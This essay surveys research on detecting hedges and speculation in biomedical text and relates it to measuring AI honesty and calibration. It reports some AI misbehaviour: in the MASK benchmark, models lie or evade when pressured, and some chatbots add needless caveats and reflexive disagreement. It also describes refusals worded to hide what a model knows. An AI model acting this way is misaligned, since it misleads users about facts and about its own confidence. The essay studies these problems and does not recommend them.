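# What research on detecting hedges and speculation teaches about measuring AI honesty

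## Hedge detection and the question of AI honesty

A hedge is wording a speaker uses to signal less than full commitment to a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "these data suggest". Hedge detection is the task of finding such wording by computer. Researchers in natural language processing worked on it most actively between about 2004 and 2014, mostly with biomedical papers. Medlock and Briscoe (2007), in *Weakly Supervised Learning for Hedge Classification in Scientific Literature*, introduced the task with two sentences about XfK89 and Felin-9, which stand for genes or proteins. In one, the results "prove that XfK89 inhibits Felin-9", and in the other, they "suggest that XfK89 might inhibit Felin-9".

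Evaluators of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now search the models' answers for the same kind of wording. Earlier researchers only had to detect a biologist's "might" and classify it correctly. Evaluators also need to know whether a chatbot's "might" belongs in its answer, and whether an answer without it would have been dishonest.

### Why a program that extracts facts must notice hedges

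A program that reads papers and fills in a table of which proteins act on which might look only for two protein names with the verb "inhibit" between them. Both of the sentences above fit that pattern, so the program would write the row "XfK89 inhibits Felin-9" twice, once from a finding and once from a guess. Anyone who consults the table later can't tell which row came from the guess. Medlock and Briscoe had in mind a system to help curators build gene databases from published papers. They considered the first sentence enough to justify the entry and the second only weak evidence for it.

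Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) point out in *The BioScope corpus* that when a hospital's clinical coder records an uncertain diagnosis as definite, this may lead to a financial penalty for over-coding. They recommend that a program either discard hedged information or present it separately from the facts.

Discarding speculation removes information that some people want. Light, Qiu and Srinivasan (2004), in *The Language of Bioscience*, report that biologists at a drug company asked for the speculative statements about a gene, while other users wanted only the definite ones. They also suggested pairing a speculation from 1985 with its confirmation in 1995, to test whether a discovery program could have found the missing link from the earlier literature. *Using uncertainty to link and rank evidence from biomedical literature* (2017) describes a later system that keeps uncertain interactions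 and ranks them by how certain the papers sound.

Light and colleagues estimated that 11% of sentences in biomedical abstracts contain some speculation. It is most common at the end, where readers look for the conclusion. In the gene-regulation abstracts that Light labelled, 57% of final sentences were speculative, compared with 6% of sentences before the last two.

The extraction problem persists with language models. In *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), three models either summarised clinical documents for another clinician or rewrote them for the patient. They turned roughly two in five of the findings they kept into flat assertions, so that "possible pneumonia" could become "pneumonia". That figure also covers denials such as "no evidence of", which make up a little over a third of the benchmark's 9,184 findings. An explicit instruction to preserve hedged statements helped,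 but even the best combination of model and task kept the original level of certainty only about 63% of the time. A model can evidently drop hedges that it is able to recognise, since one of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right level in 78.4% of cases when asked only to sort findings into five levels of certainty.

### The main resources, 2004 to 2010

Detection research needs labelled text. In each project below, annotators labelled text according to written guidelines, and other researchers used the final labels as the gold standard for scoring their programs. Each line gives the year, the kind of text and the unit labelled.

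- 2004, Light and colleagues: abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers; the sentence.
- 2007, Medlock and Briscoe: six full papers on fruit-fly genomics; the sentence.
- 2008, the Genia Event corpus, by Kim, Ohta and Tsujii (2008), in *Corpus annotation for mining biomedical events from literature*: 1,000 MEDLINE abstracts; the biological event, such as one protein binding another.
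- 2008, BioScope, by Vincze and colleagues: radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts; the hedge cue (the word or phrase that carries the hedge) and its scope, the stretch of text that the cue makes uncertain.
- 2009, FactBank, by Sauri and Pustejovsky (2009), in *FactBank 1.0*: 208 newswire and broadcast news reports; the event, judged separately for each source who takes a view of it.
- 2010, a competition for hedge-detection programs, by Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010), in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*: biomedical papers and Wikipedia paragraphs; the sentence and, for the biomedical papers, the scope as well.

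Most of the later projects labelled units smaller than the sentence, and an example from Light and colleagues shows why. It reports the isolation of HZF2, "a putative zinc-finger transcription factor". The isolation is a fact and the function is a guess, but a label on the whole sentence can record only that it contains a guess. *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2011) explains that the Genia corpus marks each event as certain, probable or doubtful, so events in the same sentence can have different marks.

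### Precision, recall and F1

Three numbers recur in this literature, and counts from Light and colleagues can be used to define them. Marc Light and a cell biologist, Vladimir Leontiev, labelled the same gene-regulation abstracts. They both called 52 sentences speculative. Light also flagged 24 that Leontiev considered definite, and Leontiev flagged 15 that Light did not. For the definitions, Leontiev's labels serve as the gold standard and Light serves as the program under test.

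Precision is the share of flagged items that are right: 52 / (52 + 24) = 0.68.

Recall is the share of true items that the program finds: 52 / (52 + 15) = 0.78.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.73.

F1 uses a harmonic mean because an ordinary average gives too high a score to a program that flags every sentence. The two annotators' table covers 531 sentences, of which Leontiev called 67 speculative. A program that flags all 531 has perfect recall and a precision of 0.13. The ordinary average of those numbers is 0.56, while F1 is 0.22. Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a program that flags nothing would classify 87% of these sentences correctly without finding any hedges.

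All three numbers measure agreement with a reader. If Leontiev misread a sentence, a program that repeats his misreading scores higher. The numbers also don't depend on whether the biological claims are true. The label "speculative" on the XfK89 sentence is correct whether or not XfK89 inhibits anything.

### Calibration

Calibration measures how well confidence matches actual outcomes. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days for which she gave a 20% chance, and so on. Similarly, if a language model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

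Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so nobody can tell from one wrong answer that a forecaster or a model is badly calibrated. It is also different from knowledge. Someone who answers a long true-or-false quiz by tossing a coin, and reports 50% confidence each time, is very well calibrated without knowing any of the answers.

Hedges make calibration harder to measure because a word like "probably" has no number attached. An evaluator has to first decide how likely a claim's wording makes it sound to a reader, then compare that expressed confidence with the share of claims that were true. The wording can be too confident or too cautious. If every answer that a model introduces with "possibly" proves correct, the wording was too cautious.

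### From "is there a hedge?" to "should there be one?"

*Enriching a biomedical event corpus with meta-knowledge annotation* cites an account on which scientists gain credibility by making the strongest claim their evidence allows, and hedge to guard against overstatement. So a "might" in a paper normally means that an experiment fell short of proof and that the author would be embarrassed to have claimed more. This isn't perfectly reliable, since the same work notes that authors use abstracts to "sell" their results, but it gave early annotators a basis for their judgments. Medlock and Briscoe told their annotators to go by the author's intended meaning rather than the presence of particular words, and didn't ask them to judge whether the author was right to hedge.

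A "might" in a language model's answer may reflect something like doubt, or it may be there because sentences on that subject usually contain one, and the wording is the same either way. The absence of a hedge doesn't reveal much either. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, found that 75.3% of the wrong answers from five models carried no hedge. A flawless hedge detector would correctly label all of those answers as unhedged but give no sign that they were wrong. To detect the problem, an evaluator also needs to measure whether the claim is true or how sure the model is of it.

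Detection survives as the first step of the newer work. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), for instance, the researchers instruct a language model to pull the hedge phrases out of each answer, leaving the factual content behind. (Papers on language models often call these phrases epistemic markers; they are the hedge cues of the older literature.)

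Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tries to learn more from the wording alone. Building on Medlock and Briscoe, among others, he sorts markers into genuine ones, which tie a claim to identifiable evidence, and "performed hesitancy", which only sounds uncertain. In 225 argumentative texts, the performed kind was about twice as dense in the models' writing as in people's. The result is suggestive, but the models had been told to acknowledge a counterargument and to engage honestly with uncertainty, and the human essayists had not, which could account for some of the extra hesitancy. The sorting also describes a style of hedging better than it describes anyone's sincerity, because a phrase that cites no evidence can still report real doubt, and one that cites evidence can make a guess look supported.

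### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, separates two properties that people tend to conflate in everyday speech. A system is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if what it says matches what it believes. Suppose XfK89 does not inhibit Felin-9. A model that believes it does, and says so, is honest but not truthful. A model that believes it does but denies it, perhaps because the user clearly wants a denial, is dishonest even though its statement is true.

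Checking whether a statement is truthful requires comparing it with the facts, whereas checking whether it is honest requires finding out what the system believes and comparing the statement with that. *Truthful AI* recommends truthfulness as the standard to enforce, partly because this avoids the question of what "belief" means for a machine. Another reason is that a developer who rewards a system for convenient falsehoods but checks it only for honesty gives it an incentive to believe them.

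A test of truth, however, does little to discourage excessive hedging. "XfK89 might inhibit Felin-9" is hard to show false whatever the experiment finds, so a model that hedged everything would rarely fail. *Truthful AI* does address overconfidence, allowing that a statement more likely true than not may still be unacceptable if its wording conveys far more confidence than it deserves. It also includes good calibration in a broader ideal of truthfulness, but considers that ideal too vague to serve as a precise standard.

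OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. Hedges do this if they fall on the claims that are likely to be wrong. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats calibration as part of honesty and asks that Claude models convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. This standard adds a comparison between the confidence a model expresses and its internal confidence, and a match between the two is called faithfulness. A model that is sure of a false claim and states it without hedging is faithful on that claim but does not help the user.

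All of this assumes that researchers can find out what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says they can sometimes read this from the model's internal workings, and calls honesty "operationally undefined" where they cannot. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) infer beliefs from behaviour instead. They first put a model under pressure to misstate a fact, for example in a press statement. Then they ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, count a consistent answer as its belief, and check whether the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest under pressure, so a test that only marked answers right or wrong would have shown steady improvement.

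Ren and colleagues treat a phrase like "some people say" as taking no clear position, and they count evasion separately from lying. Their honesty score is one minus the rate of lies, so a model that answered every pressured question with "some people say" would score perfectly, although their separate tally of openly honest answers would show that it had given none. Under Anthropic's rules, the same answer is dishonest if the model gives it to avoid controversy or to placate someone.

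## What counts as a hedge

Annotation guidelines differ on whether "some people say" is a hedge. Farkas and colleagues, who organised the 2010 competition, told their annotators to mark such phrases in Wikipedia. BioScope's annotators left them unmarked, as Vincze (2010) explains in *Speculation and negation annotation in natural language texts*. Veronika Vincze worked on both projects, so the difference was deliberate. The competition's organisers wanted to find Wikipedia articles that needed better sourcing, while the BioScope team wanted to keep guesses from being treated as facts in biomedical databases.

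An evaluator who reports that a chatbot hedges in 30% of its sentences has also chosen rules for what counts as a hedge. Another evaluator could apply different rules to the same answers and report 10% or 50%.

### Fuzzy categories and doubtful speakers

The linguist George Lakoff brought the word "hedge" into linguistics in the early 1970s, with a different meaning from the current one. In *Hedges*, Lakoff (1973) defined hedges as words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and the fuzzy things he meant were categories. When the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider asked people to rank birds by how birdlike they were, robins came first, chickens lower and penguins lower still. Lakoff used a number between 0 and 1 to represent how far something belongs to a category. He estimated, for example, that an American man who is five foot seven is tall to degree 0.3.

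A hedge changes the score. For example, "very" lowers the same man's score to 0.1. "Sort of" raises middle scores and sharply lowers the highest ones, so "a penguin is sort of a bird" is more or less true, while "a robin is sort of a bird" is false.

The hedges in these examples don't express uncertainty. A zoologist who knows everything about penguins can still call one "sort of a bird". Lakoff's list of about sixty hedges includes "very", "technically" and "often", but not "may", "probably" or "suggest". He called the list far from complete, but the omissions fit his subject, which was how well a word applies to a thing.

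Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied conversations between doctors in a paediatric intensive-care unit and distinguished two kinds of hedge. Viadrina's *Hedging*, a survey of how linguists have used the term, gives an example of each. "His feet were sort of blue" contains an approximator, which changes the content of the claim. "I think his feet were blue" contains a shield, which leaves the content alone and lowers the speaker's commitment to it. If the feet were in fact unmistakably blue, the doctor who said "sort of blue" was wrong, on Lakoff's account of "sort of", while the doctor who said "I think" was right but cautious.

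Research on hedge detection has mostly been about shields. Approximators express vagueness, which is different from doubt. Someone who has seen the exact figure can confidently say "about 40%", while "probably 41.3%" is precise but expresses doubt. The linguist John Skelton objected that the distinction seems "sustainable only in the abstract" (quoted in the Viadrina survey). He has a point, since people are often vague because they are unsure. Someone who can't remember whether the figure was 38% or 42% may well say "about 40%". The difference still matters for measuring honesty, because that speaker has made an error less likely without telling the listener how sure they are.

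### Rules for annotators

In the annotation guidelines that Light and colleagues wrote, a statement is highly speculative if it does not follow from the work presented "but could be extrapolated from it". It is mildly speculative if the work supports it directly but other explanations remain possible. Everything else is definite. Annotators could not reliably tell the two speculative grades apart. To test a claim, they could put "we know" or "we conclude" in front of it. If the result sounds contradictory, as "We know that XfK89 might inhibit Felin-9" somewhat does, the claim is perhaps speculative. The guidelines deliberately contain no rule like "mark every sentence with 'suggest' in it".

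This definition compares a claim with the evidence for it, so a claim can be speculative without any cautious wording. Light and colleagues wanted to include these unmarked speculations. A biology abstract describes an experiment, and a reader can ask whether the conclusion goes beyond it. The definition is hard to apply to chatbots because most of their answers describe no experiment, so the annotator has nothing to compare the claim with.

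Medlock and Briscoe took over Light's rule and added five more inclusions and five exclusions, after finding grey areas in a first round of labelling. Their annotators were to count these as hedges:

- a result that could be extrapolated from the work but does not necessarily follow from it;
- a report of somebody else's hedge ("have been proposed to act redundantly");
- a statement that something is unknown ("remains to be elucidated");
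- a speculative question ("whether the roX genes have the same, overlapping or complementing functions");
- a hypothesis under test ("To test whether the reported sea urchin sequences represent a true RAG1-like match");
- a phrase that refers back to a hedge ("This hypothesis is supported by our finding").

They were not to count these:

- behaviour that experiments have found in some cases but not all ("can also have functions in cell cycle regulation");
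- a confident report of other people's results ("have been shown to regulate");
- the mere existence of rival proposals ("Different models have been proposed");
- confirmation of an earlier speculation ("as was speculated previously for mammals");
- denial of an earlier hedge, as when authors show that a death is not due to the cause that earlier experiments "would suggest".

The phrase "have been proposed" occurs in both lists. In the first, it is used to say that two genes may do the same job, which could turn out to be false. The example in the second list says only that several models exist, which is true. An annotator has to work out what each sentence leaves uncertain, because the verb alone doesn't show it.

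For BioScope, Vincze and colleagues defined a speculative sentence as one that says a thing may exist, without stating unequivocally that it does or doesn't. The definition doesn't mention evidence, so the linguists who labelled the sentences could apply it without judging the biology. But it does require some speculative wording. If an author presents a guess as a fact, the sentence is speculative by Light's rule, but BioScope's annotators would not label it speculative.

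### Weasel words

For the Wikipedia half of the 2010 competition, Farkas and colleagues adopted the Wikipedia editors' notion of a weasel word, which seems to say something important but communicates something vague, misleading, evasive or ambiguous. Their example, from an article about a diet cola, is "Some people claim that this results in a better taste". A reader would want to know who claims this and how many of them there are.

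A weasel word suggests support for a claim while hiding who holds it or on what evidence. For example, "some people claim that the cola tastes better" is true if two people in the world hold that opinion. The writer has made no claim about the taste, but a casual reader may come away believing that the cola tastes better. "Probably" works differently, because a writer who says that the cola probably tastes better has made a weaker claim about the taste and is still answerable for it.

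The annotators' list of typical weasels went well beyond this. It included ordinary hedges such as "may" and "possibly", generalisations such as "widely", praise such as "legendary" and "best", and even "clearly" and "obviously", which express more commitment than a plain statement. According to the guidelines, any of these may be justifiable in context. The mixture makes sense for finding articles that need repair, because an editor wants to see boasts as well as evasions. But a hedge detector trained on these labels would learn to treat some uses of "clearly" as uncertainty.

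Under these rules, 23% of the sentences in the Wikipedia test set were uncertain, compared with 16% in the biology test set. Nobody should conclude that Wikipedia is less sure of itself than biology. The two sets followed different definitions, and the organisers had chosen many of the Wikipedia paragraphs because they contained common weasel phrases. Vincze (2013), in *Weasels, Hedges and Peacocks*, later gave this kind of uncertainty a classification of its own. (A peacock, in Wikipedia's jargon, is a puffing word like "legendary".)

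### Five kinds of semantic uncertainty

By 2012 there were enough incompatible corpora that Szarvas, Vincze and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-Genre and Cross-Domain Detection of Semantic Uncertainty*, tried to fit them into one scheme. They first set aside discourse-level uncertainty, in which a speaker leaves something out and so makes the statement vague or misleading. Weasel words belong there. What remained was semantic uncertainty, in which nobody can say, given the speaker's state of mind, whether the proposition is true or false. They divided it into five types:

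- epistemic: "It may be raining."
- doxastic, about what someone believes: "He believes that the Earth is flat."
- investigation, about a question under study: "We tested whether the drug lowers blood pressure."
- condition, about what depends on something else: "If it snows, the school will close."
- dynamic, about duties, abilities, wishes and plans: "I have to go."

Of the five types of uncertainty, only the epistemic type commits the speaker to being in doubt, which is why the distinction matters for honesty. Nobody can sincerely say "It may be raining" while sure that it is dry. But a speaker who knows that the Earth is round can report that someone else believes it is flat, or say what would follow if it were. The same word can also express different types. For example, "may" is epistemic in "It may rain" and dynamic in "Now you may open the door".

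Szarvas and colleagues then relabelled three existing corpora by type, leaving out the dynamic type, and their counts show how much a hedging rate depends on the definition. If only epistemic cues count, BioScope has 19.8 cues per hundred sentences and the news reports in FactBank have 9.8, so the biologists seem to hedge twice as much as the journalists. If all four labelled types count, the figures are 28.6 and 23.1, and the biologists seem to hedge only about a quarter more. The gap narrows because journalists often write about what other people believe and what will happen if something else does, and the broader definition includes those sentences.

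### Sentences on which the definitions disagree

Light and colleagues quote a sentence about tumours in which the level of a certain binding activity "may either be lower or higher than in the non-tumorous tissue". The sentence also says that the level varies, so "may" here means roughly "sometimes is", and Light and colleagues call it a definite statement about two possibilities. Medlock and Briscoe's rules would also not count it as a hedge, because they exclude behaviour found in some cases. But Farkas and colleagues list both "may" and "either ... or" as typical hedge cues in biology, so a hurried annotator might mark both as hedges here.

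"Not always" raises the same problem. One BioScope sentence says that signalling in one kind of cell is "not always" identical with that in another. Vincze and colleagues paraphrase this as "sometimes" and treat it as a positive assertion, neither speculative nor negated. Lakoff's list of hedges, by contrast, includes the frequency word "often", which is also among the typical weasels. This choice could matter a lot when evaluating a chatbot's answers. "Antibiotics sometimes cause rashes" is a confident and correct statement about how often something happens, and an evaluator who counts "sometimes" as a hedge will wrongly record doubt.

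The older projects disagree more sharply about admissions of ignorance. Medlock and Briscoe count "How endocytosis of Dl leads to the activation of N remains to be elucidated" as a hedge. One of Light and colleagues' examples of a definite sentence says that a complete model of some process "cannot yet be proposed". Vincze reports that the Genia corpus labels a third such sentence, which says that the role of a protein in certain cells "has not been described", as "doubtful", while BioScope labels it as "negated".

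Either label is defensible, because such a sentence is a confident statement about a gap in knowledge. The one about endocytosis (the process by which a cell takes material in) also presupposes that endocytosis leads to the activation of N, and leaves only the mechanism open. A program that discarded the whole sentence as speculation would lose that fact. Chatbots produce similar sentences. "Nobody knows why this drug works" is a definite claim about the state of pharmacology, and it may be false, even though it sounds modest.

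Whether a question counts as a hedge depends on its grammatical form. Vincze and colleagues grant that every question suggests uncertainty, but their annotators marked a question only if it contained speculative wording. The same annotators did mark clauses beginning with "whether", according to Szarvas and colleagues. So they would mark "It is unclear whether the roX genes overlap" but not "Do the roX genes overlap?", although both leave the same thing open. Medlock and Briscoe count speculative questions as hedges, but their example is also a "whether" clause inside a statement.

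Conditionals got little attention before 2012. Medlock and Briscoe's lists do not include them, and the biological texts in the 2010 competition had no labels for them. An annotator might leave them out because the speaker can be sure that one thing follows from another without being sure of either. A doctor who says "If it's bacterial, penicillin will clear it" may be unsure whether the infection is bacterial, but is fully committed to the claim that penicillin will clear it if it is.

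The Wikipedia data marks "some people claim" as a weasel, BioScope does not mark it, and the Genia corpus labels a similar phrase, "are traditionally considered to be", as probable. Medlock and Briscoe's lists do not settle whether "some people claim" is a hedge. They count reports of someone else's hedge and exclude confident reports of what others have shown, but people who claim something have neither hedged it nor shown it.

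### The same rules on a chatbot's answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a rash that appeared after they started an antibiotic. The answer has ten sentences. Four are plain facts about antibiotics, and the table below labels the other six. The first column of labels applies Lakoff's definition. The second applies Medlock and Briscoe's rules and BioScope's, which agree on all six sentences. The third applies all five types from Szarvas and colleagues. The last uses the everyday sense of hedging, which the Viadrina survey takes from dictionaries and which covers avoiding a question or a commitment, or toning a statement down to make it less risky. None of the annotation guidelines were written for chatbots, so the labels apply them by analogy, and an annotator could dispute some of the labels.

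| Sentence | Blurs a category | Speculative | Any semantic uncertainty | Everyday sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you take a photo of the rash?" | no | no | yes (dynamic) | yes |
| "You should consult a doctor." | no | no | yes (dynamic) | yes |
| "I'm an AI and can make mistakes." | no | no | yes (dynamic) | yes |
| "I can't diagnose a rash." | no | no | yes (dynamic) | yes |
| "It depends on the dose." | no | no | no | yes |
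| "The antibiotic is probably the cause." | no | yes | yes (epistemic) | yes |
| Hedging rate over ten sentences | 0% | 10% | 50% | 60% |

The oldest definition misses the only sentence that expresses doubt about a medical claim. The 50% in the third column would also fall to 10% without the dynamic type, which Szarvas and colleagues described but did not label in any corpus.

The disclaimer "I'm an AI and can make mistakes" is true of every answer the chatbot gives, so it can't help the user decide whether to trust this one. Like the statement that proteins "can also have functions" elsewhere, it describes what sometimes happens and casts no particular doubt on the antibiotic. If a developer had the model add the line to every reply, every reply would contain a hedge under the broader definitions, but users would know no more about which claims were unreliable.

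"You should consult a doctor" is advice. The speaker may doubt the diagnosis, but a physician certain of the cause would often say the same thing because the patient needs a different prescription.

A refusal makes no claim about the rash, so a hedge would have nothing to weaken. But if the chatbot had written "I can't tell what caused the rash", Medlock and Briscoe's rule on statements of ignorance would raise the rate in the second column to 20%. Under BioScope's rules, the rate would probably stay at 10%, with the new sentence marked as negated. "Can't" could mean that the chatbot lacks either knowledge or permission. If a model has a good idea of the cause but its refusal is worded as though it had none, the refusal is a false statement about the model.

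"It depends on the dose" may or may not count as a hedge, depending on what follows it. If the next sentence says which doses cause rashes, the two together state precisely how the risk varies. Without that detail, the user learns very little from a sentence that sounds informative, which comes close to the definition of a weasel.

Politeness is harder to separate from doubt, since the words can be identical. The request for a photo is an easy case because it asserts nothing. But suppose a user writes that antibiotics kill viruses, and the chatbot replies, "That might not be quite right." The model may be highly confident that the user is wrong. Medlock and Briscoe's annotators went by the author's intended meaning, so they would mark the sentence only if they took "might" as doubt rather than courtesy.

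Salager-Meyer, in *I Think That Perhaps You Should*, sets out three views of why scientists hedge: to protect themselves by avoiding absolute statements, to report accurately how certain the knowledge is, and to be polite to editors and other writers. A hedge is good evidence of what its author believes only if it was written for the second reason. The Viadrina survey cites the linguist Janet Holmes, who found that women often hedged to show solidarity with a listener rather than to express uncertainty. The survey also concludes that no expression is inherently a hedge and no clear-cut list of hedges is possible. An annotator can usually guess a human author's motive from the situation, but an evaluator of a language model needs a separate estimate of how sure the model was.

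The lack of such an estimate limits Caleb Horn's complaint in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026. Horn (2026) writes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding caveats and small disagreements even when the right answer is a plain yes or no. In his example, Claude Opus 5.5 told him that it thought a claim was literally wrong but that "a weaker version of it is plausible". He wonders whether models do this to avoid flattering the user or to seem sophisticated. The post is one user's opinion and includes no measurements.

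A hedge detector would probably flag the sentence because it contains "I think", which is a shield, and "plausible", which is an epistemic cue. But Horn objects that the strong version of a claim is sometimes correct as it stands. When it is, the model's mistake is calling the claim wrong, and removing "I think" would only make that mistake sound more confident.

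## Hedge words and why counting them misleads

The simplest hedge detector is a list of words. While labelling gene-regulation abstracts, Marc Light noted 14 words, word fragments and phrases that seemed to mark speculation: "may", "likely", "unlikely", "suggest", "propose", "promise", "possibl", "potential", "insights", "putative", "in part", "at least", "point toward" and "further investigation". Light and colleagues wrote a program that labelled a sentence speculative if it contained any of these strings and definite if it didn't.

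The program searched for strings of letters rather than whole words, so it would find "in part" inside "in particular" and "promise" inside "immunocompromised". It would also flag "at least six patients", which expresses no doubt. Because the list leaves out "might", "could" and "probably", the program would classify "XfK89 might inhibit Felin-9" as a definite statement.

### The list against a trained classifier

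Light and colleagues compared the list with a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled sentences how much each word counts for or against a label. On full abstracts, the list found 79% of the speculative sentences (its recall), but only 55% of the sentences it flagged were speculative (its precision). The support vector machine had a higher precision, 84%, but found only 39% of the speculative sentences.

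These errors greatly affect a count. In a text with 100 speculative sentences, a program with the list's precision and recall flags about 144 sentences, and one with the classifier's flags about 46. Someone who saw only the totals might think they came from two different texts, one with three times as much hedging as the other.

The two programs were scored on different texts. Light had built the list from the gene-regulation abstracts, so he and his colleagues tested it only on the 100 abstracts about turmeric, while the classifier's score covers both topics. They counted 48 speculative sentences among the 738 about turmeric, or 6.5%, compared with 14% of the gene-regulation sentences. A program that flagged nothing would therefore be 93.5% accurate on the turmeric abstracts, only slightly worse than the list's 95%.

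### Learning new cues from "suggest" and "likely"

Medlock and Briscoe wanted a program that could find hedge cues without anyone labelling thousands of sentences for it. They had 300,000 unlabelled sentences from papers on fruit-fly genomics. Their approach was weakly supervised, which means that the program started from cheap, imperfect labels and added to them by itself. It worked like this:

1. Collect starting examples, or seeds. Every sentence that contained "suggest" or "likely" went into a speculative set, which gave 6,423 sentences. For the non-speculative set, the researchers drew 8,830 sentences at random and spent a couple of hours removing speculative ones, which left 7,541.
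2. Score every word by the probability that a sentence containing it is speculative. By Bayes' rule, P(speculative | word) = P(word | speculative) × P(speculative) / P(word). In its raw form, this is the share of the sentences containing the word that are in the speculative set. If "might" occurs in 90 speculative sentences and 10 others, it scores 0.9.
3. Score every unlabelled sentence by combining the scores of its five most speculative words, as though each word were independent evidence.
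4. Move the highest-scoring 0.1% of sentences, about 300, into the speculative set, and the lowest-scoring 0.1% into the other set.
5. Recalculate the word scores from the larger sets and repeat.

The program can learn "might" this way because authors often write that results "suggest" something "might" be so. "Might" gets a high score from the seeds, and the program then uses it to find sentences that contain "might" but not "suggest".

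The raw score in step 2 gives a perfect 1 to a word that occurs only once, if that one sentence is speculative. When Medlock and Briscoe used raw scores, the top words included "TAFb" and "Mohanty", which were there by chance. They fixed this by adding a constant to the counts, so that a word had to occur more often to score highly. If the constant was too large, common words such as "that" and "be" rose to the top instead. With a moderate constant, the first five were "suggest", "likely", "may", "might" and "seems". "Taken" and "Together" don't express doubt, but they were also in the top fifteen, presumably because they often appear near words that do, as in "Taken together, these findings suggest".

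To turn sentence scores into labels, someone has to choose a cut-off. A higher cut-off generally raises precision and lowers recall. Medlock and Briscoe reported the break-even point, which is the value at which the two are equal. After 150 rounds, their program reached about 0.76 on six hand-labelled papers, compared with 0.60 for Light's list. (The second figure is only a rough equivalent, since a fixed list has no cut-off to adjust.)

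At the break-even point, precision equals recall because the program flags exactly as many sentences as are speculative. The six papers contained 380 speculative sentences, so at a break-even point of 0.76 the program would flag 380 sentences, about 289 of them correctly. It would wrongly flag about 91 and miss another 91. Its estimate of the hedging rate would be exactly right even though about a quarter of its flags were wrong. That may be enough if only the rate matters, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model hedges the claims it is unsure of needs the individual flags to be right.

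The program also missed hedges that didn't resemble its seeds. One was "There is no clear evidence for cytochrome c release during apoptosis", where "clear evidence" would normally signal confidence. It also flagged as a hedge a sentence saying that certain components "can be localized" within a neural system. Medlock and Briscoe considered that a plain statement of what sometimes happens, but noted that "could" in place of "can" would have made it a strong candidate for a hedge.

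### Weights and grammar

Kilicoglu and Bergler (2008), in *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles*, tried to solve such problems with more linguistic knowledge. They started with 63 cues from the linguist Ken Hyland and used dictionaries to add synonyms and related nouns, for a total of 190. They gave each cue a weight from 1 to 5. "May" and "might" got 5, typical hedging verbs such as "suggest" got 4, and "could" got 3 because it often means "was able to". A synonym got one point less than the word it came from.

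The program then adjusted these weights according to the grammar of the sentence. A hedging verb gained two points if a "that" clause followed it and one point if an infinitive did. Otherwise it lost a point. This helps separate two senses of "appear". In "numerous gaps appeared between ommatidia" (the units of an insect's eye), the verb means "came into view", and its weight falls from 4 to 3. In "mutations appear to affect fitness", it expresses doubt, and the infinitive raises its weight to 5.

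Words of certainty, such as "prove", "show" and "clear", counted as hedges only after a negation. This rule covers "no clear evidence", which Medlock and Briscoe's program had missed. A clause beginning with "whether" was worth three points even if the sentence had no other cue.

The program added up the points for each sentence. Under these rules, "Our results suggest that XfK89 might inhibit Felin-9" should score 11: four for "suggest", two for the "that" clause and five for "might". The version with "prove" should score zero.

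With a cut-off of 3, the program had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.86 on Medlock and Briscoe's six fruit-fly papers. It did nearly as well on four papers from the journal *BMC Bioinformatics*, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.85. When Kilicoglu and Bergler instead calculated the weights from 521 labelled sentences, the break-even point fell from 0.85 to 0.80 on the fruit-fly papers and from 0.82 to 0.70 on the *BMC Bioinformatics* papers. One reason was that "speculate" received a low weight because it had occurred in few sentences, though all of them were hedged.

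Even with a good program, the measured hedging rate depends heavily on the cut-off. The published precision and recall imply that the program flagged about 35% of the fruit-fly sentences at a cut-off of 1, 25% at a cut-off of 3 and 5% at a cut-off of 7. Human annotators labeled 25% of the sentences as hedged. Kilicoglu and Bergler could tell that 3 was the right cut-off only because they had those labels.

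The program still missed "Little was known", because it didn't treat "little" as a negation, and wrongly flagged "we could not find any RAG-like sequences", in which "could" is about ability. Grammar doesn't always separate the meanings of a word. Kilicoglu and Bergler quote a table note in which an empty cell "indicates that" the researchers did not use a certain query, and a finding that "indicates that" a protein is required for signalling. The first explains a symbol and the second is a cautious inference, but the program gives both the same bonus because both have a "that" clause.

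### The same word in different kinds of text

A word can be a reliable hedge cue in BioScope's hospital reports and a poor one in its research texts. In the most striking case, Vincze and colleagues report that annotators marked "or" as speculative in 98.08% of its uses in radiology reports but only 8.85% of its uses in biology abstracts.

The difference comes from how people use the word. A radiologist who writes "viral or reactive airways disease" is offering two possible diagnoses without choosing between them. A biologist who writes that cells "were treated with insulin or glucose" knows which cells got which. A program that flagged every "or" as a hedge would be right 98% of the time in radiology reports and 9% of the time in biology texts.

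"Appear" isn't always a hedge in BioScope, too. In one sentence, certain larvae "usually appear 2 d after their heterozygous siblings", which is a confident report of when they emerged. A fruit-fly researcher has more reason to use the word this way than a chatbot answering questions about tax law, so a list of hedge words that works well on one kind of text may need different words for the other.

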